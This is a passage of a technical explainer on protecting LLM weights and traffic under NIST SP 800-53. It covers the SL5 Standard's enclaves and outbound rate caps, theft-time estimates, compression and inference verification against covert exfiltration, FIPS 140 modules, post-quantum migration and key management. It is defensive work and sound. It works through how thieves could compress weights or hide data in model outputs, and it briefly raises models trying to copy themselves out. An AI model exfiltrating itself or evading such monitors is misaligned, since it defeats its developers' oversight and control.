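*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into an overlay on SP 800-53. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort with participants from AI companies, data center operators and government, published this preliminary version 0.1 in March 2026. The overlay is voluntary and has no connection to NIST's own overlay project. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized hardware, because the task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they decide they need it.

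The design assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more and more of a model's value from internal research, and less from selling access to it. This affects the design because a model that serves only its own developer needs a much smaller outbound connection. They also count the models as possible insiders that might try to copy themselves out, although this version has no measures specific to that threat.

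The design has two layers. The outer one, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped but can include several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. The enclaves are how the standard applies SC-7(21), the enhancement on isolating components. That enhancement has two blanks, which Thiergart and colleagues fill in as follows:

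| Blank in SC-7(21) | Value in the SL5 Standard |
|---|---|
| Components to isolate | Weight Enclaves |
| Functions they support | Training, inference, fine-tuning, interpretability research (studying a model's inner workings) and other work that needs direct access to the weights |

Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility. Enclaves can't connect directly to each other over a network, and any transfer too big for the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media. Other rules cover encrypted chip-to-chip links and accelerator memory that the host computer can't read.

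For SC-7(10), the standard calls for hardware that caps the rate of data leaving each enclave. An attacker who controls the server could change software limits, though they would be cheaper. The hardware cap is supposed to limit the outflow even if every other defense fails and nobody detects the attack. Monitoring, traffic analysis and bandwidth accounting supplement the cap.

The standard states that this approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary. If they aren't, the organization needs other controls. The standard doesn't specify the cap, and an appendix lists the threshold as an open question. The standard also lets each organization decide how often to run exfiltration tests, which is the only value SC-7(10) leaves blank.

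### How long a theft would take

The time needed to copy a model is easy to estimate. If the weights take up S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, the copy takes

T = 8S/B seconds.

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each occupies 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Transferring it out takes about 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s, an ordinary speed for a server, and 185 days at 1 Mbit/s.

The cap can't be lower than the traffic that users need. A completion streaming at 50 tokens per second, with about four bytes of text per token, uses 50 × 4 × 8 = 1,600 bits per second. The next table sets the cap at exactly the bandwidth needed for a given number of simultaneous completions.

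| Simultaneous completions | Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6 Mbit/s | 116 days |
| 100,000 | 160 Mbit/s | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6 Gbit/s | 2.8 hours |

With a thousand streams, the standard's assumption holds comfortably. With a million, about what a popular public chatbot might need, it fails because the users together receive data equal to the model's size every three hours. That case doesn't arise on an air-gapped network, which can't serve the public. But a company that automates its research might run 100,000 copies of a model at once, and if all of them send their full output across the boundary, the cap would delay the theft of the weights by little more than a day.

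This is presumably why Thiergart and colleagues discuss ways to send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before a response leaves, combine results, or send only a high-level plan for weaker models outside to carry out. Systems that exchange a lot of data with the model can move inside the enclave.

Splitting the service across separate sites also slows the theft of weights. If a hundred sites each handle 10,000 streams, each site needs only 16 Mbit/s, and an attacker who controls one site needs 12 days to copy the weights instead of 2.8 hours. An attacker who controls all hundred sites still needs only 2.8 hours.

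The table assumes the worst case, in which the thief uses the entire connection. Users would then get no answers, so somebody would notice. A thief who takes a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long. The table is also optimistic because it counts only text. Many services wrap each token in a message much longer than the token, so a cap on total traffic has to be higher unless the service sends tokens in batches.

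A delay is useful only if someone is likely to notice the theft in the meantime. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day, which gives the thief a probability of success of

(1 − p)^T, with T in days.

The paper assumes a daily detection chance of p = 0.1%, at which a thief who needs 185 days succeeds 83% of the time. If the defender can raise that chance to 1%, the thief's success rate falls to 16%. A rate cap therefore works against undetected attempts only if the copy takes longer than the weights stay valuable. At 1 Mbit/s, a 2 TB model would have to be worthless after six months, which is a strong assumption.

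### Compression by both sides

A thief can compress model weights before sending them out. Developers compress models to make them run faster, but their methods have to leave a model that works immediately. Brown and colleagues point out that a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with further training. They estimate that a thief could therefore shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time needed to steal it from months to days.

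The evidence is better for the lower end of that range. Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after being compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained. The original scored 56.5%. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The figures beyond 100 come from Llama 3 70B, which was tested only for how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not for how well it performed.

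Sixteenfold compression would still shrink the 2 TB model to 125 GB and cut the 116 days at a thousand streams to about a week. Brown and colleagues trained a model to be harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3–10%.

The defender can also compress the model's answers. Language models predict text well, so a small one on each side of the boundary can encode answers very compactly. Rinberg and colleagues reduced chatbot responses to about a tenth of their size without losing any text. They started from about 15 bits per token rather than the 32 used above, so the traffic here would shrink roughly twentyfold. The cap for a thousand streams could then fall from 1.6 Mbit/s to 80 kbit/s, and even the 125 GB copy would take 145 days to send.

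The two kinds of compression therefore roughly cancel out, so the ratio of model size to number of users still matters about as much. With a million streams and both sides compressing, the theft takes three and a half hours.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more drastic method, in which the large model sends only yes-or-no answers instead of text. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks the large model ten questions about it, so only ten bits cross the boundary. Where the small model had failed and the large one could succeed, this fixed 23–72% of the answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones.

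These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The large model had access to the correct answers when it replied, and on the easier benchmarks the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Nobody has tested the method on open-ended writing. The word-for-word compression also requires both sides to compute exactly the same predictions, which inference software doesn't always do. An operator might reasonably start by asking for shorter answers, which roughly halved the compressed size in the same study.

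Model weights can be stolen much faster through a service that sends images as well as text. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, stealing a 1.8-trillion-weight model through a text-only service takes about 188 days, even after 32-fold compression. If each user also receives one image a day, it takes less than four days. They suggest keeping the language model's servers physically separate from the systems that send finished images and audio to users, so that the strict limit applies only to text.

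### Checking that answers come from the model

A thief who controls the inference server can hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers that go to approved users in the approved format and stay under the cap. Inference verification can detect this by having a separate, trusted server rerun a request on the same model and check whether the model was likely to produce the answer that was sent. Software bugs can also cause mismatches, so the checks help operators find those too.

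*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on four open-weight models. For the largest, with 30 billion weights, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That slows theft by a factor of at least 200. In the paper's example, stealing a 1 TB model through a service that sends about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

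Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a check runs constantly over millions of responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a statistical test that an operator can check after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test quickly caught every attacker who didn't know the random numbers the server used to pick tokens. Attackers who knew them could sometimes send a few hundredths of a bit per token without being caught within 250 responses.

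At 0.03 bits per token, a thousand streams leak 1,500 bits per second, so leaking the 2 TB model would take over 300 years. A million streams would cut this to about four months, or eight days with sixteenfold compression. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or three minutes of a single stream. The paper acknowledges that verification can slow bulk theft but can't protect small secrets.

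### The cost for distributed training

The single-facility rule is a burden for companies that train one model across several data centers. The sites have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections that training computes for the weights. A full gradient contains one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. A connection fast enough for training is therefore fast enough to steal the weights, and a speed limit can't prevent the theft without also preventing the training. Compressing the gradients allows a lower limit, but a thief can compress the weights too.

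Thiergart and colleagues admit that distributed training "may prove infeasible" under their rule. Their one example of an alternative, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which couriers carry gradients between sites on encrypted drives once a day. They ask for better ideas and for evidence on whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a nation-state. If the links can, the task force may be able to relax the rule.

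### What Illinois requires

The SL5 Standard is voluntary, but some states have begun to regulate how developers protect weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York already had laws based on the same template.

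Under the statute, the framework duty, including the part on weights, starts on January 1, 2028, as do yearly independent audits. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* says developers must have these safeguards from January 1, 2027. The Act takes effect on that date, but many of its main duties start later, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out.

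The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Government agencies are exempt. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The Act doesn't specify any control, so a company could satisfy it with or without a bandwidth limit. It also doesn't define "unreleased", which leaves some doubt about whether the term covers models that the public can use through an API but can't download. A theft of weights is in itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury.

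### The benefits agency's 140 GB

The agency's fine-tuned model is much smaller than a frontier model, so it is quicker to steal. An attacker could copy it out over a 1 Gbit/s connection in 19 minutes. Answers for a hundred caseworkers using the assistant at once need only 160 kbit/s, and a cap at that rate would lengthen the theft to 81 days. To apply SC-7(21), the agency would name the inference server and the model store as the components to isolate, and cap the connection from the inference server to the gateway.

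The embedding model makes this cap harder to apply because it runs on the same server and returns about 4 KB of numbers for every question, more than the text of a typical answer. Rebuilding the vector index would send 4.1 GB through the capped connection and take more than two days. The simplest solution is to move the embedding model to another machine, assuming that it is a public model and the agency would lose nothing if someone copied it.

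A backup of the model store has to move all 140 GB. If the agency exempts the backup connection from the cap, a thief could use that connection to steal the weights. The agency can avoid the exemption by keeping the backup inside the isolated segment or on encrypted drives.

For the tests in clause (b), the agency could put a 140 GB file of random numbers on the inference server, ask a tester with administrator rights to get it out, and measure how much data leaves, by which route, and how long it takes anyone to respond. The tester should also try to get out a small amount of data. A 2 KB passage from a claimant's case notes would cross the capped connection in a tenth of a second, so the agency has to rely on its flow rules and output filters to protect it.

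## Cryptographic modules and keys

A thief who copies an encrypted model file can't use it without the key. SC-13, Cryptographic Protection, requires an organization to decide where it uses cryptography and which type each use needs. SC-12, Cryptographic Key Establishment and Management, requires the organization to manage keys according to its own rules for generating, distributing, storing, accessing and destroying them.

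For the benefits agency, the list of uses under SC-13 could have four entries:

- encrypting the connections that carry prompts, completions, passages and weights
- encrypting the stored copies of that data
- encrypting keys with other keys
- signing model files that have passed the agency's import checks, so that the inference server can detect a file that someone has altered

The agency has less freedom in choosing the types. Agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must follow FIPS 140, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, so they usually enter "FIPS-validated" in the second blank. For cloud providers, FedRAMP refers to its separate rules on cryptographic modules.

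### Algorithm, implementation, module and product

"Uses AES-256" and "FIPS 140-3 validated" are different claims, though sales material often treats them as one. An approved algorithm is a method, such as AES, that a NIST standard permits. A tested implementation is specific code that a laboratory has checked against known inputs and outputs. A validated module is a specific version of cryptographic software or hardware that a laboratory has tested as a whole and that holds an active certificate. A product that contains a validated module may still use other code for some of its encryption.

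According to an archived NIST page from 2008, a product does not meet the standard just because it implements an approved algorithm and has algorithm certificates.

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a public database of certificates, lists the Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go. The library's AES code has algorithm certificate A8028, and the module as a whole has certificate #5581, which is active until November 12, 2031. Neither certificate covers the programs that developers build with the library.

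### What FIPS 140-3 covers

FIPS 140-3 applies to everything inside a module boundary that the vendor defines. For a software library, the boundary usually encloses the library's own files. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists what the laboratory examines there: whether the algorithms are approved and correct, whether the module can erase its keys, and whether it tests itself at start-up.

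The standard has four levels, which differ most visibly in physical protection. Level 1 requires no special physical protection and suits ordinary software. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, such as a broken seal. At Level 3, the hardware must resist tampering and erase its keys if someone opens the cover. At Level 4, it must detect an attempt to penetrate it from any direction. The Go module is at Level 1, and its certificate lists physical security as not applicable.

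That certificate also has a caveat that it gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. In an LLM deployment, a separate key service generates many of the keys, so the agency needs evidence about that service too.

A laboratory tests a software module on particular combinations of operating system and processor, called operating environments. The same module on a different kernel or container base is outside the tested configuration (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). The validation program lets a vendor or user affirm that the module still works there, but no laboratory has checked. This matters for LLM software because developers often distribute it as containers on whatever base image they prefer.

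### The modules in the example deployment

Suppose the agency's application server and gateway are written in Python, the tool proxy in Go and the vector index in Rust. Each language gets its cryptography from a different source.

| Component | Source of its cryptography | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for incoming requests | The operating system's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | Module version, and whether the container base is a tested environment |
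| Gateway, for writing to the log store | A second copy of OpenSSL inside a Python database package | Whether any certificate covers this copy |
| Tool proxy | Go's own cryptographic library | Whether the developers selected the validated version when they built the program |
| Vector index | AWS-LC, a C library that the Rust code calls | Whether this is the validated build or the ordinary one |
| Storage service | Disk encryption in the Linux kernel | The kernel module's certificate, which is separate from OpenSSL's |
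| Key service | A hardware security module (HSM), a device that holds keys and uses them internally | Firmware version and level |

The case in the second row is easy to miss. Some Python packages include their own copy of OpenSSL so that they install without a compiler. Switching the operating system to FIPS mode restricts the system's own modules to approved algorithms, but such a package will keep using its private copy.

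Suppose the agency's security plan states that validated cryptography protects all claimants' data in transit. That may be true for five of the six rows, but the gateway logs every prompt and completion, so all of them pass through the unvalidated copy. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext, so the whole log counts as sent across the network unencrypted.

If a package encrypts traffic with its own copy of OpenSSL instead of the validated one, an eavesdropper still couldn't read the traffic. The private copy may use the same algorithms as the validated one, and it could even be newer. The more practical danger is that nobody maintains it. When the agency patches OpenSSL on the host, the copy inside the package doesn't change. Hurst notes that a single program can contain several built-in versions of OpenSSL, used for different jobs. If the agency can't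 rebuild the program, it depends on the manufacturer to say which version does what.

### How an assessor would find the extra copy

The White House budget office told agencies in June 2026 to build an inventory of their cryptography, mainly to prepare for quantum computers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) recommends automated tools that read software bills of materials (lists of a program's components), search code for cryptographic functions and scan the network for protocols. The results go into a central "cryptographic bill of materials".

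These tools can miss a library that a developer compiled into another program, because it may not appear as a component. An assessor should therefore also inspect the running gateway. A list of the process's loaded libraries would show two copies of OpenSSL in different folders. A compiled-in copy has no file of its own, so the assessor can search the program for OpenSSL's version string.

A connection test can also help. The assessor offers the component only ChaCha20-Poly1305, a sound cipher that NIST has not approved. If the component accepts, it isn't restricted to approved algorithms. A refusal proves little, because an unvalidated library can be configured with the same restriction. CIQ's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* also warns that enabling FIPS mode is not the same as being validated, so the assessor still has to match the exact version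 to a certificate.

The agency could fix the gateway by rebuilding the database package against the operating system's OpenSSL. Some packages also use MD5, an obsolete hash function, for harmless tasks such as naming cache files, and they can fail when a module in FIPS mode blocks it. That tempts developers to turn off FIPS mode for the whole program.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

Many products still relied on certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, when those certificates expired on September 21, 2026. The remaining certificates then moved to a historical list, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. NIST still "supports the purchase and use of these modules for existing systems", and agencies decide when to move to FIPS 140-3 modules only. An older NIST page is more explicit that agencies may continue using the modules "for existing systems only".

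Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* quotes the validation program as saying that agencies "should not include" historical modules in new procurements. Revocation is stricter, and *FIPS 140-2 Expiration* notes that agencies may not use a revoked module at all.

If the benefits agency's assistant was already running in September, the agency can keep its FIPS 140-2 modules and buy more of them for that system. According to CIQ, it also has to document a risk decision. An assistant that it starts building now should use modules with active certificates. The rule is unclear for an agency that adds an LLM to a case-management system it has run for years, because NIST's transition page doesn't define "existing system". The authorizing official would have to decide whether the gateway and inference server are part of the old system or a new one. Treating them as a new system seems safer, since almost all the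 software is new.

Finding a replacement may be difficult. FedRAMP (2026) reported that in July, 285 modules were waiting in review and another 234 were in laboratory testing. It gave cloud providers three options:

- switch to a module that already has a FIPS 140-3 certificate
- stay on the historical module until its successor has one
- move to the successor early

A provider that chooses either of the last two has to track the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP declined to recommend one.

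### A validated version or a patched one

Validation applies to a fixed version, so it doesn't cover a later security fix. Suppose researchers find a serious flaw in the validated OpenSSL module and the developers release a fix the next day. The agency can run the validated version, which has a publicly known flaw, or the patched version, which no laboratory has tested.

In a January 2025 policy, FedRAMP distinguished a "validation module stream", which delivers only validated updates, from an "update stream", which delivers the latest fixes whether or not they are validated. FedRAMP generally preferred patched but unvalidated modules to validated ones with known flaws. According to SafeLogic's *FedRAMP and FIPS 140 Compliance Requirements*, providers could choose either stream, but those on the update stream had to show that they submitted major new versions for validation within six months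 of release.

That preference makes sense because a published flaw gives attackers a definite target, and a fix usually changes a small part of the code. A hurried fix can introduce a new error that laboratory testing might have caught, but waiting for the testing would leave the agency exposed to the original flaw for months.

The newer rules, in FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), treat the two streams alike but vary by the provider's certification class. Providers in Classes A and B "may" use modules with active validations, or update streams of those modules. Class C providers "should" do so, and Class D providers "must". Every provider has to document which modules protect federal customer data and whether each is validated or from an update stream.

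FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that these classes replace the old impact levels. If Class C replaces moderate, as its position suggests, a provider hosting the benefits agency's model could use an unvalidated module without breaking FedRAMP's rules. The agency would see this in the documentation and have to decide whether to accept the module, because FIPS 140 applies to the agency's data whatever the FedRAMP class.

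The rules are optional until January 1, 2027, for providers on the traditional authorization path, and those already authorized have a grace period until June 1. An agency may therefore work with providers under either policy in December 2026.

In October, FedRAMP added a note that an algorithm introduced in an update doesn't count as part of the update stream if the validated version didn't have it. This affects the federal government's move to quantum-resistant algorithms, its largest cryptographic project.

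### Traffic that someone can record now and read later

In most encrypted connections, the two sides use a public-key method, usually based on elliptic curves, to agree on a secret key, and then encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher such as AES. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key step. Symmetric ciphers are much less affected, and Regenscheid (2026) confirms in slides on NIST's plans that those with at least 128 bits of security stay approved.

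Nobody is known to have such a computer, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and wait. What matters is how long the data stays sensitive:

year sent + years of sensitivity > year when someone can break the key exchange

If this holds, the attacker will be able to read the recording while its disclosure can still do harm. A claimant's medical details from 2026 may be sensitive for 40 years, so they are exposed if a suitable computer exists before 2066. Vought writes that such a computer may arrive in the coming decade.

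Storage won't deter the attacker. If 100 caseworkers each ask 50 questions a day, with prompts of 12 KB, the agency sends

100 × 50 × 12 KB = 60 MB

of prompts a day, or about 15 GB over 250 working days. A consumer memory stick could hold several years of them.

The full 140 GB model crosses the network whenever the inference server restarts. If that transfer uses one connection, an attacker who breaks its key exchange can decrypt the whole model. Modern connections generate a fresh key for every session, which protects the transfer if someone later steals the server's long-term private key, but not if an attacker can break the key exchange itself.

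For most developers, recorded weights are probably less of a worry than recorded prompts, because a model from 2026 will have little commercial value by the late 2030s. The benefits agency's model differs because its weights may contain traces of claimants' records. In both cases, the attacker first needs access to a link that carries the traffic, which is harder to get inside the agency's own network than on the way to an outside provider.

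### The federal timetable

NIST published three standards for post-quantum cryptography in August 2024. The two most relevant here are ML-KEM, for establishing keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. ML-KEM is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which NIST (2025) defines as a set of algorithms that two parties can use to establish a shared secret key over a public channel.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), the final version of IR 8547 from October 2026, sets out how NIST will retire the older methods. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030. A deprecated algorithm is still allowed, but its user accepts a risk. NIST will disallow both after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*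 (2026).

Vought's memorandum sets earlier dates for the most sensitive systems.

| Deadline | What must change | Which federal systems |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2030 | Key establishment | High-impact systems, high-value assets and other systems with highly sensitive data |
| 2031 | Digital signatures | The same systems |
| 2035 | Everything that remains | All others, depending on risk and available products |

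The assistant is a moderate-impact system, so the 2030 deadline doesn't apply automatically. But Vought tells agencies to include systems with data they expect to remain "mission-sensitive in 2030", and claimants' records almost certainly qualify. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

The move to post-quantum signatures can wait longer because an attacker can't forge a signature retroactively. Regenscheid lists an ML-DSA-44 signature at 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA-3072. The extra size can strain some networks, but it is negligible for a model file of several gigabytes.

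During the transition, agencies may use a hybrid key exchange. The two sides run a traditional exchange and a post-quantum one, then derive the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. Vought calls this an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to agencies. A hybrid exchange could ease the problem with FedRAMP's note on new algorithms, since the traditional half can come from validated code. Ivezic reports that the final IR 8547 confirms a FIPS 140 path for hybrid exchanges.

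### Too few validated modules

Hurst found that in December 2026, 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records covered the new algorithms ML-KEM or ML-DSA, 17 of them for software and six for HSMs. OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate (#5586) about 19 months later, in November 2026. Vendors still have to put the validated version into their products and test it.

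Six of the eight software certificates that cover ML-DSA were issued that month. The eight include certificates for OpenSSL, the Go module and AWS-LC, the three libraries in the benefits agency's own software. An agency that builds its own components could therefore start now, but one that buys them has to wait for its suppliers. Past cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Pogorelec, 2026).

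Migration may need to finish sooner than the timetable requires. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased AI models had found the weaknesses that prompted the warning.

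The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies' joint statement named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. The companies said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. If the flaws affect today's key exchanges, an attacker might not need a quantum computer to read recorded prompts, but no public information confirms this.

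*AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers about the new algorithms, which Anthropic released on November 30. One presents a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of this family of algorithms. The sensible response to both announcements is for the agency to keep its choice of algorithm in configuration files, as Vought advises, so that it can change the algorithm without new software.

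### A key hierarchy for the agency

If one key encrypted everything, anyone who obtained it could read everything, and replacing it would mean re-encrypting every file. Envelope encryption avoids this by using separate layers of keys. To store a model file, the agency's storage service follows these steps:

1. It asks the key service for a new data key.
2. The key service generates a random 256-bit key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted under a key-encrypting key.
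3. The storage service encrypts the file with the readable copy, erases that copy from memory and stores the encrypted copy beside the file.
4. When the inference server starts, it sends the encrypted copy to the key service, which checks the server's identity and returns the readable key.

Key-encrypting keys are encrypted under a root key that never leaves the HSM in readable form. The agency could set up the layers as follows.

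| Key | What it encrypts | Where it is kept | When the agency replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | All key-encrypting keys | Inside the HSM | Every few years |
| Key-encrypting key for weights | Data keys for model files | Key service, encrypted under the root key | Every year |
| Key-encrypting key for the vector index | Data keys for the index and its backups | The same | Every year |
| Key-encrypting key for logs and histories | Data keys for that month's records | The same | Every month |
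| Data keys | One model file, one part of the index or one day's log | Beside the data, encrypted | With each new file |

SC-12 leaves all these periods to the agency. SC-28(3), Cryptographic Keys, requires keys to be protected in storage by safeguards that the organization names or by a hardware-protected key store. No baseline includes this enhancement, so the agency would have to add it. The agency should also apply it to the gateway's private key, which identifies the gateway to other components and is often stored in an ordinary file.

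Rotation is cheap with this design. If the model is stored as 28 files of 5 GB, it has 28 data keys, each about 40 bytes long when encrypted. Replacing the key-encrypting key means re-encrypting

28 × 40 bytes = 1,120 bytes

instead of 140 GB. But this doesn't help if a data key has leaked, because the file itself is still encrypted under that key. The agency then has to re-encrypt the file, and it can't do anything about copies that the thief already has.

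Encrypting each month's logs with a separate key makes deletion easier. When a month's records reach the end of their retention period, the benefits agency destroys that month's key, and every copy becomes unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. Losing a key by accident also makes the data unreadable. SC-12(1), which is only in the high baseline, requires organizations to keep information available if users lose their keys. The agency could retrain a lost model, but it couldn't recreate its logs, so it needs a protected backup of the root key.

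The key service should give each component only the keys it needs. The inference server can decrypt the data keys for weights but not those for logs. This protects against stolen drives and careless backups. An attacker who controls the inference server can still request the weights' keys, because the server is authorized to use them. The agency could allow such requests only at start-up and raise an alarm otherwise, or have the key service release keys only after hardware has attested to the server's software.

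All the encryption in this hierarchy is symmetric, so a quantum computer isn't a serious threat to the stored files. (Vought's appendix advises against "symmetric-key-based protocols" without explanation, but NIST's continued approval of symmetric ciphers suggests that this advice doesn't apply to stored data.) The weak point is the connection to the key service, which carries readable data keys. An attacker who records this traffic and copies the encrypted files could later use a quantum computer to recover the keys and decrypt the files. The connection carries very little data and should be among the first to get post-quantum key exchange. The key service and HSM also have to support the new algorithms, as Vought points out.

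### Keys when a provider runs the model

If the agency moves the assistant to a cloud provider, it has roughly three choices for managing keys. The provider can create and manage all of them. The agency can manage its own keys inside the provider's key service, where it sets the access rules, sees a record of each use and can disable a key. Or the agency can keep the root key in its own HSM, so the provider's service has to contact the agency whenever it needs a key it doesn't already hold.

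SC-12(6), Physical Control of Keys, requires an organization to keep physical control of the keys when an outside provider encrypts its stored information. Only the agency's own HSM clearly meets this requirement. The enhancement isn't in any baseline, and it adds a risk that the assistant can't restart if the HSM or its connection fails.

None of these choices keeps prompts secret from the provider while the model is running, because the inference server needs them in readable form. Customer-held keys for stored data would not have stopped the 2026 prompt thefts from three inference providers. If the provider also supplies the model, the agency's keys don't protect the weights, only what the agency adds, such as its index, logs and fine-tuning data.

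### What a certificate leaves unexamined

FIPS 140 validation doesn't cover the program that calls the module, the rules on who may use the keys, or the people who manage the keys. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), the researcher Mariia Bakhtina says that a FIPS 140 certificate guarantees nothing about the application or the system around the module. For example, a validated module would not have protected DeepSeek's open database.

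A certificate also reflects only what was known when it was issued. Bakhtina's team found that about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities it matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after certification. Most of the team's data concerns Common Criteria, a broader certification scheme for security products, so the share for FIPS 140 modules may differ.

Even inside the boundary, validated modules have had serious flaws. 808bits lists several. ROCA was an error in how certain chips generated RSA keys, which let attackers work out private keys from public ones. EUCLEAK let someone with physical access to a device extract a key from its electromagnetic emissions. Dual_EC_DRBG was a random number generator that NIST approved and later withdrew over suspicions of a back door. In another case, the self-tests that FIPS requires caused a flaw that made a certified YubiKey (a small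 hardware login key) weaker than the consumer model.

Laboratory tests might have caught some of these, but not a weakness in an approved algorithm, because every correct implementation has that weakness. The same would be true of the mathematical flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, if those flaws affect approved algorithms.

Certificates also don't guarantee that customers use the validated configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy validated HSMs from one large vendor turn FIPS mode off. This is a single anecdote, but an assessor can easily check whether FIPS mode is on.

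Agencies still have good reason to require validation. Few employ anyone who could judge whether a vendor's encryption code is sound. 808bits credits the program with driving out a generation of worthless products and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum. Validation also gives an agency something definite to check, because a certificate number refers to one version of one module. An agency is likely to discover the extra copy of OpenSSL in its gateway if it has to name a certificate for every connection, but it probably won't look if it only has to state that it encrypts its traffic.

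## Encrypting model traffic between machines

SC-8, Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity, requires an organization to protect the confidentiality of transmitted information, its integrity, or both. SC-8(1), Cryptographic Protection, requires it to use cryptography to prevent disclosure, detect changes, or do both. The U.S. Department of Education selects both options for SC-8 and SC-8(1). The benefits agency should too, because an attacker who altered a passage on its way to the model could change what the assistant tells a caseworker.

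### What counts as transmitted

NIST applies SC-8 to internal and external networks and to any component that can send information, from servers to fax machines and radios. The control therefore covers a prompt that travels three meters from the gateway to the inference server, as well as embeddings, log entries, and the 140 GB of weights that the server reads over the network at start-up. It is less clear whether SC-8 covers data that passes between two programs on one machine, and most assessors would probably treat that data under SC-4 (shared resources) and SC-39 (process isolation).

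Cloud providers used to apply the requirement only to traffic that crosses the system boundary and some key streams inside it, according to the consultancy InfusionPoints (2020). By 2020 FedRAMP was insisting on encryption for every protocol that supports it, even inside the boundary. FedRAMP's later guidance, which Cloudaware's *SC-8 Transmission Confidentiality and Integrity (L)(M)(H)* reproduces, applied the control to all data in transit. Its examples, all of which an LLM deployment can easily have, included traffic between containers, from a load balancer to a server, and from a server to storage, as well as backups and log collection.

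FedRAMP is now withdrawing that guidance because almost no provider tries to exceed a stated minimum, according to its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026). Providers with existing certifications generally switch at their first independent assessment completed after January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 many security plans probably still follow the old list.

FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* leaves the choices in the current text of SC-8 and SC-8(1) open, so each provider makes and records its own. An agency renting a model service should check that the provider chose to protect confidentiality as well as integrity. Both requirements apply to Classes B, C and D, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) confirms that Class B is the former Low level. FedRAMP therefore requires encryption in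 transit even for low-impact cloud services, although NIST's low baseline doesn't include SC-8.

### How two machines set up a TLS connection

NIST names TLS and IPsec as suitable mechanisms for SC-8(1). Most LLM software uses TLS. Version 1.3 works roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a list of the ciphers it supports and a temporary public key that it generated for this connection.
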